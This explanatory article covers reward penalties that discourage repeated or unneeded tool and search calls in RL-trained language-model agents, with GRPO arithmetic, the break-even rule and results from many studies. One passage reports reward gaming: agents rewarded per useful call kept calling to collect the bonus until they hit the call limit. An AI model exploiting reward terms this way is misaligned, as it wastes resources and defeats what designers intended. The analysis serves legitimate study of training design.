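# Penalties for repeated tool and search calls in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

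## How search agents are trained and why they repeat calls

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, or use other tools, while it works on a question. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a large number of questions, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The resulting agents often make unnecessary calls. They send the same query twice, reword a query and get the same pages back, or look up facts that the model could have given unaided. Every call takes time, costs money, and uses up context, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. Designers have therefore added terms to the reward that penalize calls, cap the total penalty, or require queries to differ. The effect of such a term depends on the behaviour that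 the rest of the reward already encourages.

### One trajectory

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent's work as a loop. The model reasons about what information it still needs, writes a query, and receives the results as extra text in its context. It repeats these steps until it writes a final answer. One complete attempt, from question to answer, is called a trajectory or rollout.

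A model is asked, "Which religious order founded the oldest Catholic university in Pennsylvania?" It reasons that it must identify the university first, so it searches for "oldest Catholic university in Pennsylvania". One of the returned passages names Villanova University. The model then searches for "Villanova University founders", finds a passage that names the Order of Saint Augustine, and answers "the Augustinians". This trajectory contains two calls, and each returned information the model needed to answer the question.

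The question is simplified from one that Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) use in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* to show how agents search too little. An agent trained with Search-R1, an early training method for search agents, assumed that the University of Pennsylvania was Catholic and stopped searching. Another, trained with AutoRefine, chose Saint Francis University, which is Catholic but not the oldest. Any penalty on calls risks making such errors more common.

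### Outcome reward and GRPO

Search-R1 rewards one thing, an exact match between the final answer and the reference answer, according to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). For a question x and a trajectory y, Jin and colleagues write this as

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

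An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Some early systems added a small term to it, such as the format reward that *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists beside exact match. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, a wrong answer in the right format receives a small reward, and a right answer in the wrong format has its reward reduced by the same amount. Neither exact match nor the format reward depends on the number of calls.

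The training algorithm turns rewards into updates. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of G trajectories for the same question and scores each against the others. The score is the advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages a trajectory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, give the formula as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

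where R_i is the reward of trajectory i. Suppose a group has eight trajectories, of which four end in the correct answer. The mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from that mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct trajectory gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.94.) With invented call counts, the group might look like this:

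| Trajectory | Calls | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 20 | correct | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 20 | wrong | 0 | −1 |

Trajectories 1 and 4 receive the same reward, so nothing in the reward discourages the eighteen extra calls. GRPO applies a trajectory's advantage to every token (word fragment) the model wrote in it, so training reinforces the superfluous queries in trajectory 4 as much as the useful ones, and discourages the superfluous queries in trajectory 8 as much as everything else there. These effects would roughly cancel over many groups if wasted calls were unrelated to correctness. But trajectories with more searches tend to be correct more often, at least on hard questions, and the net effect is then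 to encourage more calls of every kind, useful or not.

The GRPO loss complicates this slightly because it averages over the tokens of each trajectory. If trajectory 4 is ten times as long as trajectory 1, each of its tokens carries a tenth of the weight. This favours short trajectories among the correct ones but long trajectories among the wrong ones, because the penalty for a long failure is spread over more tokens. Lee and colleagues divide by a fixed length instead of the trajectory's own length.

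A group whose trajectories are all correct gives no signal, because every reward equals the mean. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) derive a more general bound in *RAGEN-2*. When advantages are computed by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the part of the update that comes from the task is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An outcome reward therefore gives no signal about calls on easy questions that every trajectory answers correctly, which are the questions where an agent could drop calls at the least risk. A penalty for calls would restore a difference between such trajectories, but in methods that divide by the standard deviation, the division rescales the penalty and can make a small one act like a large one.

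### Three kinds of wasted call

An exact repeat is a call that has the same arguments as an earlier one and returns the same result. In the Villanova example, the agent would send "Villanova University founders" a second time and get the same passages. A program can detect exact repeats by comparing strings. The definition includes the result because some repeated calls are legitimate. For example, an agent checking whether a long computation has finished sends the same command each time and waits for a different reply.

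A near-duplicate query is a request for the same information in different words. For example, an agent might search for "who established Villanova University" after it has already retrieved the passage about the founders. String comparison doesn't catch such queries, so detecting them requires a similarity measure and a threshold. Any threshold will misclassify some queries, because rewording a query is also the sensible response to a failed search.

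An unneeded call is one the agent could have skipped and still answered correctly. For example, after reading that the Augustinians founded Villanova, an agent might search for the university's enrolment, which the question doesn't require. A check for repetition would miss this call because both the query and the pages are new. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between searches for something the model could have answered from its own parameters and searches that continue after the agent has collected enough evidence. Whether a call is unneeded also depends on the model making it. In one of the paper's training runs, the share of questions that the model could answer without any search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so some calls that were necessary early in the run were unneeded later.

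A remedy for one of these kinds of call may not stop the others. An agent can get around a ban on exact repeats by changing a word, which makes the call a near-duplicate. It can get around a similarity threshold by searching for something irrelevant, which makes the call unneeded. A fixed penalty per call applies to all three kinds, but it applies equally to the two calls that found the answer.

### How call counts move during training

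Tang and colleagues trained a search agent from scratch on outcome reward alone. By step 50, the proportion of trajectories with no search had fallen to nearly zero. The proportion of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence kept rising and approached about 50%. This is fairly direct evidence that an outcome reward can lead to unneeded calls, because the researchers measured those calls rather than inferring them from the total number of searches.

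Totals on their own are much harder to read. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VGR-Searcher*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that searches the web for both text and images. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's trajectories and then applied reinforcement learning with a binary reward for a correct answer, eight trajectories per question, and advantages normalised within each group. The algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Nothing in the reward paid for calls or charged for them. The run lasted 77 updates, and the averages for its first ten and last ten were as follows:

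| Average per trajectory | Updates 1–10 | Updates 68–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.432 | 0.603 |
| Turns | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| Tool calls | 143.4 | 174.7 |

Calls went up by 22% while the agent got better at the task. Accuracy on ten outside benchmarks also improved, from 66.2% before reinforcement learning to 68.9% after it. The agent made about 2.3 calls per turn in both windows, so the extra calls came mostly from taking more turns. Image searches and image readings account for only about 3 of the 31 extra calls.

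This run does not prove that the extra calls were wasted or that they helped. The curves count every call, including unsuccessful ones, and do not separate new queries from repeated ones. Reward could have risen because the agent got better at reading its results, while its searching grew for other reasons. In 34.1% of training episodes, the agent came so close to filling its 262,144-token context that the surrounding software made it stop and answer. Some of those searches were probably unproductive, but the questions were hard enough that others may have needed more context.

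The number of calls per episode can also change direction during training. *SciLENS* (2026), which describes an agent for scientific research, reports about 48 calls per episode at the start of training, then a brief dip, then a climb to a peak of nearly 58, while reward rose steadily. The reward combined several criteria, including whether evidence supported the agent's claims, so part of the climb may be a response to those criteria.

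Lee and colleagues counted distinct queries, which is a better measure. Their agent's average rose to more than six over training, and the share of relevant documents it retrieved also rose, as one would hope if the additional queries were useful. Their training adds a step in which the model reviews its own trajectory, and it penalizes repeated reviews but not searches. The same experiments show that a falling count can be a bad sign. Under AutoRefine, with a limit of 32 turns, the agent fell to an average of fewer than one search per question, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

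Call counts also depend on the tool. When Jin and colleagues trained agents with a search engine that returned random noise, the agents learned not to search. Agents trained with a weak keyword-matching engine searched often and less efficiently, while stronger engines made learning more stable. A high count may therefore come from poor results that make the agent keep trying. There is also no normal count to compare against. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 1.25 searches per question on seven question-answering benchmarks, less than a hundredth of the number VGR-Searcher used on its much harder questions.

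### Agents caught in repetition

Reinforcement learning can also narrow what an agent writes until it says nearly the same thing every time. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained small agents on a gambling game, two grid puzzles and an online-shopping task, and called this failure the "Echo Trap". In the gambling game, the agent chooses between two options named Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, its reasoning included varied guesses about what the names implied. By step 150, it wrote almost identical statements that it would pick Dragon, without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the model trains on its own output. In their account, a phrasing that happens to precede a reward becomes more likely, appears more often in the next batch, and is reinforced again. In one puzzle run, an early warning sign was a sharp drop in the spread of rewards within groups at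 step 40, before average reward collapsed at step 90.

The Echo Trap concerns repeated reasoning, which can occur without repeated calls. In one shopping trajectory from *RAGEN*, a small agent wrote the same sentence about looking for beige pillows turn after turn while it clicked on a product, then one colour, then another. A penalty on repeated tool calls would not have applied, because each click was different.

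*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation by government AI institutes from several countries, measured repetitive action and stagnant reasoning separately. It tested two unnamed open models, "Model E" and "Model F", on cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. It defined repetitive action as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns, and stagnant reasoning as a word overlap above 75% between consecutive reasoning steps (by the Jaccard measure, shared words divided by all words used).

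| Share of samples | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive action | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |

Seah and colleagues attribute Model E's repeated actions to its repeated thoughts. This explanation fits Model E but not Model F, which repeated its calls in more than three times as many samples as it repeated its reasoning. An agent can evidently repeat a call even when it words its reasoning differently.

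The definition of repetitive action misses near-duplicates, and it misses exact repeats if the agent does anything else in between. It also ignores what each call returned, so it can count calls with different effects as repetitive. In the evaluation's example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a running program three times, which in some programs would be three different moves.

Seah and colleagues also counted redundant tool messages, the total number minus the number of distinct ones. Model E scored very low, often close to zero, on puzzles where it produced many redundant messages. Repetition did not necessarily cause the low scores. An automated reading of the transcripts found repetitive actions far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, so difficulty could well produce both. Raising Model E's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 increased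 the number of distinct tool messages by about 142%, but the average score fell by about 39%.

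## Charging a fixed price for each call

The simplest way to discourage wasted calls is to charge for every call. The reward is the outcome reward minus a fixed amount λ, the per-call cost, for each of the N calls in the trajectory:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda N$$

With a penalty of λ = 0.02 per call, a correct answer scores 0.96 after 2 calls and 0.60 after 20, so training now favours the shorter attempt. The penalty also applies to useful calls. Whether the agent keeps making them depends on how λ compares with how much a search raises the chance of a correct answer.

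### When a search pays

Suppose an agent can either answer at once, with probability p₀ of being correct, or search once and then answer, with probability p₁. Its expected reward is p₀ in the first case and p₁ − λ in the second. Searching pays when

$$p_1 - p_0 > \lambda$$

With a fixed penalty of λ per call, the designer considers a call worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than λ. At λ = 0.1, for example, a search has to raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

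The same rule applies to later calls, but some calls are useful only in combination. In the Villanova example, the first search finds the name of the university, which does not answer the question. That search adds almost nothing by itself, so the two searches together have to add more than 2λ. Searching therefore has to add more on questions that need a long chain of searches than on questions that need only one.

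If an agent searches only when the gain exceeds the penalty λ, its decision to search suggests that p₀ is low, meaning that the model does not know the answer. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) base a training method on this idea in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*. They penalize searches during training, then treat an attempt to search as a sign that the model should decline to answer from memory.

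### Charging only correct answers

Many designers add a correctness gate, which applies the charge only when the final answer is correct:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times (1 - \lambda N)$$

The expected reward after one search is now p₁(1 − λ), and searching pays when

$$p_1 - p_0 > \lambda p_1$$

On an easy question p₁ is close to 1 and the gate changes little. On a hard question p₁ is small, and so is the gain that a search needs to show. With λ = 0.1 and invented probabilities:

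| Question | p₀ | p₁ | Gain | Gain needed without gate | Gain needed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The agent should skip the search on the easy question under both rules. On the hard question, searching makes a correct answer five times as likely. Without the gate, searching still has a lower expected reward than guessing (0.10 − 0.10 = 0, against 0.02), because the penalty also applies in the nine cases out of ten where the answer is wrong after a search. With the gate, the expected reward for searching is 0.09.

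The ungated penalty does more damage in GRPO. Suppose the agent cannot yet answer a question, and a group of four trajectories makes 1, 2, 5 and 8 calls and all fail. At λ = 0.1 their rewards are −0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, with a mean of −0.4. Subtracting the mean gives +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 (after division by the standard deviation, the extremes become about +1.1 and −1.5). Training therefore reinforces the trajectory that stopped after one call, although the one with eight calls may have come closest to the answer. Such groups occur mostly on hard questions, so the agent learns to give up early where searching matters most. With a gate, all four rewards are 0, so the group does not push the agent toward more or fewer calls.

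*TAR* (2026), a method for agents that search with both text and images, spares failed trajectories for this reason. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) already penalized only correct answers, multiplying their score by a penalty factor if the agent searched at all, so further searches add no penalty. Tang and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per search only if the answer is fully correct, and they vary that amount with the question because questions differ in how much they need search. *TreeFlex* (2026) penalizes specific faults, such as a failed action, only in correct trajectories. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) penalizes a correct trajectory only if its group contains at least two correct ones.

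Because the gate applies the penalty only to correct answers, failed trajectories can make any number of calls without losing reward. An agent that repeats one query twenty times and then answers wrongly gets the same 0 as an agent that fails after one call. Loops are probably common in failed attempts, so a gated penalty misses much of the behaviour that designers want to remove.

The gate also does not guarantee that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. At λ = 0.1, a correct answer after eleven calls scores 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, while a wrong answer scores 0. To prevent this, the designer has to choose λ small enough for the longest useful trajectory or limit the total charge. *TAR*, which bases the charge on how much the answer relied on the search results, deducts at most 0.15 from a correct answer.

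### A simulated test of the break-even rule

The break-even rule is hard to check on a language model, because nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for each question. *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford course project by Srinivasan, avoids this problem with a simulated environment in which the experimenter sets both probabilities. Each task needs a calculator, a lookup in a small database, or both, and the agent has to infer which type of task it has from the features it sees. With the right tool, the agent almost always succeeds. Without it, the probability of success is 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.1 on hard ones.

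The agent is a network of about 6,000 parameters, trained with PPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group of attempts. Srinivasan trained it under three rewards, each of which also subtracts 0.01 per step. The first gives a reward only for a correct answer. The second subtracts 0.05 per tool call, whether or not the answer is correct. The third adds 0.1 for each call to a tool that suits the task and subtracts 0.05 for each call to any other tool. The last column below is accuracy minus 0.1 per call, which Srinivasan uses to compare the three rewards.

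| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per task | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.997 | 1.32 | 0.865 |
| Per-call cost | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.885 |
| Bonus for useful calls | 0.980 | 8.09 | 0.171 |
| No tools (for comparison) | 0.535 | 0 | 0.535 |

The per-call cost removed about a quarter of the calls and lost 1.2 points of accuracy. Srinivasan then varied λ and counted calls separately by difficulty:

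| λ | Easy calls | Medium calls | Hard calls | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.998 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.982 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.975 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 0.973 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.925 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.727 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.535 |

These numbers fit the break-even rule closely. The right tool adds about 0.1 on easy tasks, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.9 on hard ones. After subtracting 0.01 for the extra step, a single call should stop being worthwhile at λ = 0.09, 0.49 and 0.89. About a third of the tasks need both tools. On those, two calls produce only one gain, so the agent should stop calling at roughly half these values (0.04, 0.24 and 0.44). On medium tasks at λ = 0.30, the agent should therefore use tools only when one is enough, which averages about two-thirds of a call per task. It made 0.71.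 On hard tasks at λ = 0.50, the rule also predicts about two-thirds of a call, and the agent made 0.68.

Accuracy minus cost was highest, at 0.894, for the agent trained with a penalty of λ = 0.10 per call. This is expected, because the measure also subtracts 0.1 per call. A designer still has to decide how much each call should count against accuracy before choosing λ.

The bonus failed because the agent could collect it repeatedly. A second call to the right tool still added 0.1 to the reward, minus 0.01 for the step, so the agent kept calling until it had almost reached the limit of ten steps. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a full-sized language model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to use chemistry tools. One version of the reward gave credit for making the calls in a reference solution and had no penalty for other calls. The model averaged 18.33 calls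 per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of the model's calls were to a tool it had already used, and in 97% of episodes it reached its call limit without answering. Rewards that also counted precision, the share of calls that belonged to the reference solution, kept the average number of calls within 0.1 of the reference.

Srinivasan's environment is small and artificial. The tools never fail, the success rates are set by hand, and the network is too small to have any language or knowledge of its own. The pattern also depends on tools being helpful but optional. In a version where one correct call was both necessary and sufficient, the agent made about one call per task at every λ up to 0.5 and none at λ = 1. The study shows that an agent can learn to follow the break-even rule under favourable conditions, but larger models have not always done so.

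### Tool collapse

Tool collapse occurs when an agent stops using a tool, or never learns to, because the reward favours answering directly. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this failure in an agent that answers questions about live video. The agent sees the four most recent frames at low resolution and can answer from them, zoom in, recall an earlier event, or wait for more video.

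In their analysis a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses η, and an action a with cost C(a) loses λC(a). If p(a) is the accuracy after using the tool and p₀ the accuracy of a direct guess, the tool has a lower expected reward than guessing when

$$p(a) - p_0 < \frac{\lambda\, C(a)}{1 + \eta}$$

With η = 0 and a penalty of 1 per call, this is the earlier break-even rule. Penalizing wrong answers means a smaller gain in accuracy can justify a call, because preventing an error now avoids a penalty of η as well as adding a reward of 1.

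Li and colleagues then work out what happens when training compares each trajectory with the group mean. Let π₀ be the share of trajectories that answer directly, μ₀ their expected reward, and μ_tool the average expected reward of those that use a tool. If every tool falls below the bar, the expected advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{tool}] = -\pi_0(\mu_0 - \mu_{\text{tool}}), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{direct}] = (1 - \pi_0)(\mu_0 - \mu_{\text{tool}})$$

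The average advantage is negative for tool calls and positive for direct answers, so training shifts the agent from tools to direct answers. A tool that is better than the others can still keep a positive advantage for a while. Suppose direct answers have a mean reward of 0.60 and three equally common tools have mean rewards of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42, so that μ_tool is 0.50. The best tool falls below the group mean only when more than 80% of trajectories answer directly. But the agent moves towards that point as it uses the weaker tools less, and then it begins to use the best tool less too.

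The experiments support part of this account. Li and colleagues trained two models with a penalty on the visual tokens that each tool adds, both with and without a bonus for evidence that makes the correct answer more likely. Without the bonus, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, never zoomed in, and its overall accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 62.6% with the bonus. Its accuracy had been 59.1% after training on example trajectories, before reinforcement learning. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still zoomed in on 15.1% of questions without the bonus, compared with 25.8% with it, but its accuracy without the bonus also fell during reinforcement learning, from 64.1% to 62.3%.

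"Collapse" may be too strong a word for the smaller model, which zoomed in on only 0.06% of questions before this training, so its rate could hardly fall. The comparison also varies the bonus and leaves the charge in place, so it cannot show how much of the damage the charge caused. The charge was small. With the reported weights (λ = 0.03, η = 0.5, and costs scaled to at most 1), a 2-point gain in accuracy is enough to offset it. The proposition would therefore explain the result only if zooming in helped very little on the training questions. Li and colleagues argue that low-resolution frames are often enough for guessing on ordinary training clips, but they had deliberately mixed in harder ones.

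*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions in 22 languages, and the model could call a translation tool up to twice. One version had no penalty for using the tool, while another lost a flat 0.1 in reward per call, whether or not the answer was correct. "Low-resource" languages are those with little text to train on, such as Hausa and Quechua.

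| Task | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, free tool | Accuracy, flat charge | Tool use, free | Tool use, flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, high-resource | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 77.2% | 0.3% |
| Multiple choice, low-resource | 49.3% | 76.0% | 48.7% | 66.2% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics, low-resource | 30.1% | 62.8% | 51.5% | 92.7% | 27.8% |

In high-resource languages, the penalty removed nearly all translation with almost no loss in performance. In low-resource languages, it removed translation that the model needed. The break-even rule cannot explain the low-resource result. Even if the model translated twice for every low-resource multiple-choice question, it would lose 0.2 to the penalty and score 0.76 − 0.20 = 0.56 on average. The model trained with the penalty scored at most 0.487, so its policy was worse by the same reward it was trained on.

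Jayarao and colleagues attribute the collapse in tool use to a feedback loop. The model occasionally guesses correctly in a language it does not understand, and the reward ranks that guess above correct answers that used the tool. The model then guesses more and translates less, which produces more such comparisons. A correctness gate does not break the loop, because these guesses are correct. A version that compared penalties only among correct answers collapsed in the same way. Every setting of λ led to the same low level of tool use. Rescaling rewards within groups may contribute to this.

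A charge does not always lower accuracy, however. When *Search-G1* (2026) removed the charge for searching from its reward, the agent searched more and gave fewer exactly correct answers, on average over four runs. The original reward also encouraged the agent to rely on the evidence it found, which may have kept the charge from discouraging useful searches.

### What the charge should measure

A fixed penalty per call treats all calls alike, although some take far more processing time than others. *Cost-Aware Retrieval-Augmentation Reasoning Models with Adaptive Retrieval Depth* (Hashemi, Rühle and Rajmohan, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model running on one graphics processor took an average of 0.0568 milliseconds to read a token and 0.4098 milliseconds to write one, about seven times as long. At these speeds, a call with a 20-token query and a 150-token result takes about 17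 milliseconds to process. If the same query returns a 3,000-token page, the call takes about 179 milliseconds.

This matters most when the agent controls how much a call returns. Hashemi and colleagues modified Search-R1 so that each query returns one document and the agent can then request any number of additional ones. If the designer charged only for queries, the agent could request fifty documents for the price of one. They therefore tried two other charges, one on the total number of tokens, read or written, and one on estimated latency, with each token weighted by the times above. In the PPO version, a trajectory with outcome r (1 or 0) and cost c receives

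$$R = \max(\epsilon r,\; r - \alpha c)$$

with ε = 0.2. A wrong answer always gets 0, so the formula contains a correctness gate, and a correct answer never gets less than 0.2 however much it cost. The GRPO version has no gate. It normalises costs within the group and subtracts them from every trajectory's advantage, so a cheap failure again scores better than an expensive one.

They report that latency fell by about 16–20% and exact match rose by about 5% in relative terms, compared with Search-R1. The two gains have different causes, as their results for the PPO version show:

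| Model | Exact match, Natural Questions | Latency (ms) | Exact match, HotpotQA | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 88.8 | 0.433 | 96.3 |
| Additional documents, no charge | 0.497 | 103.0 | 0.469 | 107.6 |
| Additional documents, token charge | 0.491 | 83.9 | 0.465 | 91.1 |
| Additional documents, latency charge | 0.493 | 70.4 | 0.468 | 82.9 |

Accuracy rose because the model could request more documents. The penalties lowered accuracy by at most 0.006 in these columns. The latency penalty cut latency by 32% on Natural Questions and 23% on HotpotQA, compared with the version without a penalty. Hashemi and colleagues set α to the highest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy on held-out questions.

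On Natural Questions, the latency penalty also led the agent to write less and read more than it did under the token penalty, so it took 16% less time despite processing slightly more tokens (991 against 977). In one example, the agent needed the locations of two national parks and found only one in its first document. It asked for the next document instead of writing a second query.

Prices can also be in money. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAO-ARAG*, train a planner that decides which modules should handle a question. One module rewrites the question, others split it into parts, retrieve documents, select among them, or write the answer. Selecting documents costs about $0.00021 per use and rewriting a question about $0.00009, so a count of module calls would charge the same for two steps whose prices differ by a factor of more than two. Their reward is

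$$R = \text{F1} - \alpha\,(\text{token cost} + \text{turn cost} + \text{search}) - \text{format penalty}$$

where F1 measures the overlap between the answer and the reference. Token cost is the dollar cost of the modules, scaled so that the most expensive workflow counts as 1. Turn cost stands for delay, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search term is 1 if the workflow retrieves documents and 0 otherwise. There is no correctness gate.

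Because of the scaling, a workflow that retrieves documents incurs as large a penalty for searching as for using the most heavily penalized combination of language-model modules, whatever the original units were. Chen and colleagues note that all three terms could be converted into money, but they weight them equally and suggest that this may be one reason their results fluctuate as α changes. Quality fell rapidly above α = 0.2, where the planner began to produce workflows that were too simple. This drop is expected under the break-even rule. In their tests, adding simple retrieval to a language model raised F1 by about 8 points on Natural Questions and 7 on HotpotQA, so at α = 0.2 the search penalty alone is more than twice the average gain from retrieval.

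Their best average F1, 52.9 against 49.8 for the strongest alternative, comes from a planner trained with no penalty (α = 0). That planner still retrieved exactly once per question on the three sets of simpler questions and between 3.1 and 3.5 times on the four sets whose questions need several facts. The counts probably stayed low partly because the planner chooses from a short menu of modules and cannot keep searching indefinitely.

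*SlimSearcher* (2026) measures a trajectory's tool use as a weighted sum of its calls, with a separate weight for each type of tool, but it sets every weight to 1, so the sum equals the number of calls.

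## Why a small penalty can act like a large one

The break-even rule compares λ, the penalty per call, with the accuracy that the call adds. GRPO, however, divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty's effect depends on how much the rewards differ for other reasons. When every trajectory in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the penalty, and a penalty of 0.005 per call has almost the same effect as one of 0.5.

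### How the weight cancels

*TAR* states this as a lemma. Let the reward of trajectory i be c − βz_i. Here c is a base reward that every trajectory in the group shares, z_i is whatever the designer penalizes (the number of searches, for example), and β is the weight of the penalty. Subtracting the group mean removes c and leaves −β(z_i − z̄). The standard deviation of the rewards is βσ_z, where σ_z is the standard deviation of z. GRPO software usually adds a tiny constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives

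$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{-\beta (z_i - \bar z)}{\beta \sigma_z + \epsilon} = -\frac{z_i - \bar z}{\sigma_z + \epsilon/\beta}$$

The weight β now appears only in the term ε/β. When βσ_z is much larger than ε, that term is negligible and the advantage is approximately −(z_i − z̄)/σ_z, which doesn't depend on β.

Suppose all eight trajectories in a group are correct and four of them searched once. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the four that searched score 0.95 and the others score 1. The mean is 0.975 and every reward is 0.025 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.025. The trajectories that searched get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. With a penalty of 0.005, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation shrink to 0.0025, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. With ε = 0.0001, the penalty would have to fall to about 0.0002 before the advantages halved in size.

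A wrong answer also gets an advantage of −1 when half the answers in its group are wrong. GRPO therefore discourages a single search on an easy question as strongly as an error on a question of medium difficulty.

The advantage does depend on how many trajectories searched:

| Searchers among eight correct trajectories | Advantage of each searcher | Advantage of each non-searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
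| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

The rarer a behaviour is within the group, the stronger the signal on each trajectory that contains it. An agent that has almost stopped searching is discouraged most strongly from the few searches it still makes on questions it answers correctly. An agent that almost always searches gets a large positive advantage for the one trajectory that skipped the search, even if that trajectory reached its answer by luck. This fits *Translate-R1*, where every penalty setting led to the same low level of tool use.

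### When the weight does matter

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the standard deviation comes mostly from the difference between rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose four of eight trajectories are correct, two of which searched once, and the penalty applies only to correct trajectories. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95, 0.95 and four zeros. Their standard deviation is about 0.49, so the correct trajectories get advantages of +1.05 without a search and +0.95 with one. That gap of 0.10 falls to 0.01 when the penalty is 0.005, so it shrinks in proportion to the penalty, as a designer would expect.

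*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through the same arithmetic for vision-language models (VLMs) that can zoom in on parts of an image. In a group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers, a penalty difference of 0.05 becomes an advantage gap of between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on how many answers are correct. (The paper's software divides by G − 1 rather than G when it computes the standard deviation, which makes the figures slightly smaller.) With seven correct answers, the gap is 0.14. If the eighth answer is correct too, and half the trajectories made the extra call, the gap rises to about 1.9.

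Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, make the opposite complaint, that a mild penalty has almost no effect. They write the reward as accuracy plus α times an efficiency term. They show that for small α, the advantage is the accuracy advantage plus a correction proportional to α. This derivation requires accuracy to vary within the group, so it does not apply to all-correct groups. They also argue that the large variance of accuracy weakens the efficiency signal. But the standard deviation of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.5, so dividing by it at least roughly doubles the penalty. The division enlarges the effect of correctness by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays where the designer set it.

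The two complaints apply at different stages of training. If an agent answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, all eight trajectories are correct with probability p⁸. That is 0.4% at p = 0.5, 17% at p = 0.8 and 43% at p = 0.9. If half the trajectories search and the gated penalty is 0.05, the average gap in advantage between correct trajectories with and without a search is about 0.11 at p = 0.5 and 0.94 at p = 0.9, so the penalty becomes roughly eight times as strong without any change in its weight.

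Tuning the weight in a short run at the start of training can therefore mislead the designer. A designer who sees only a small drop in calls may raise the weight, even though the penalty's effect would have grown anyway as the agent improved. Lowering the weight later does little in the all-correct groups, which by then produce most of the pressure to make fewer calls.

Without a correctness gate, the same problem occurs at the start of training. The lemma applies when base rewards are equal, and they are all 0 in a group where every answer is wrong. The four failed trajectories in the earlier example would get the same advantages at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 0.1, so making an ungated penalty small does not stop it from training the agent to give up early on hard questions.

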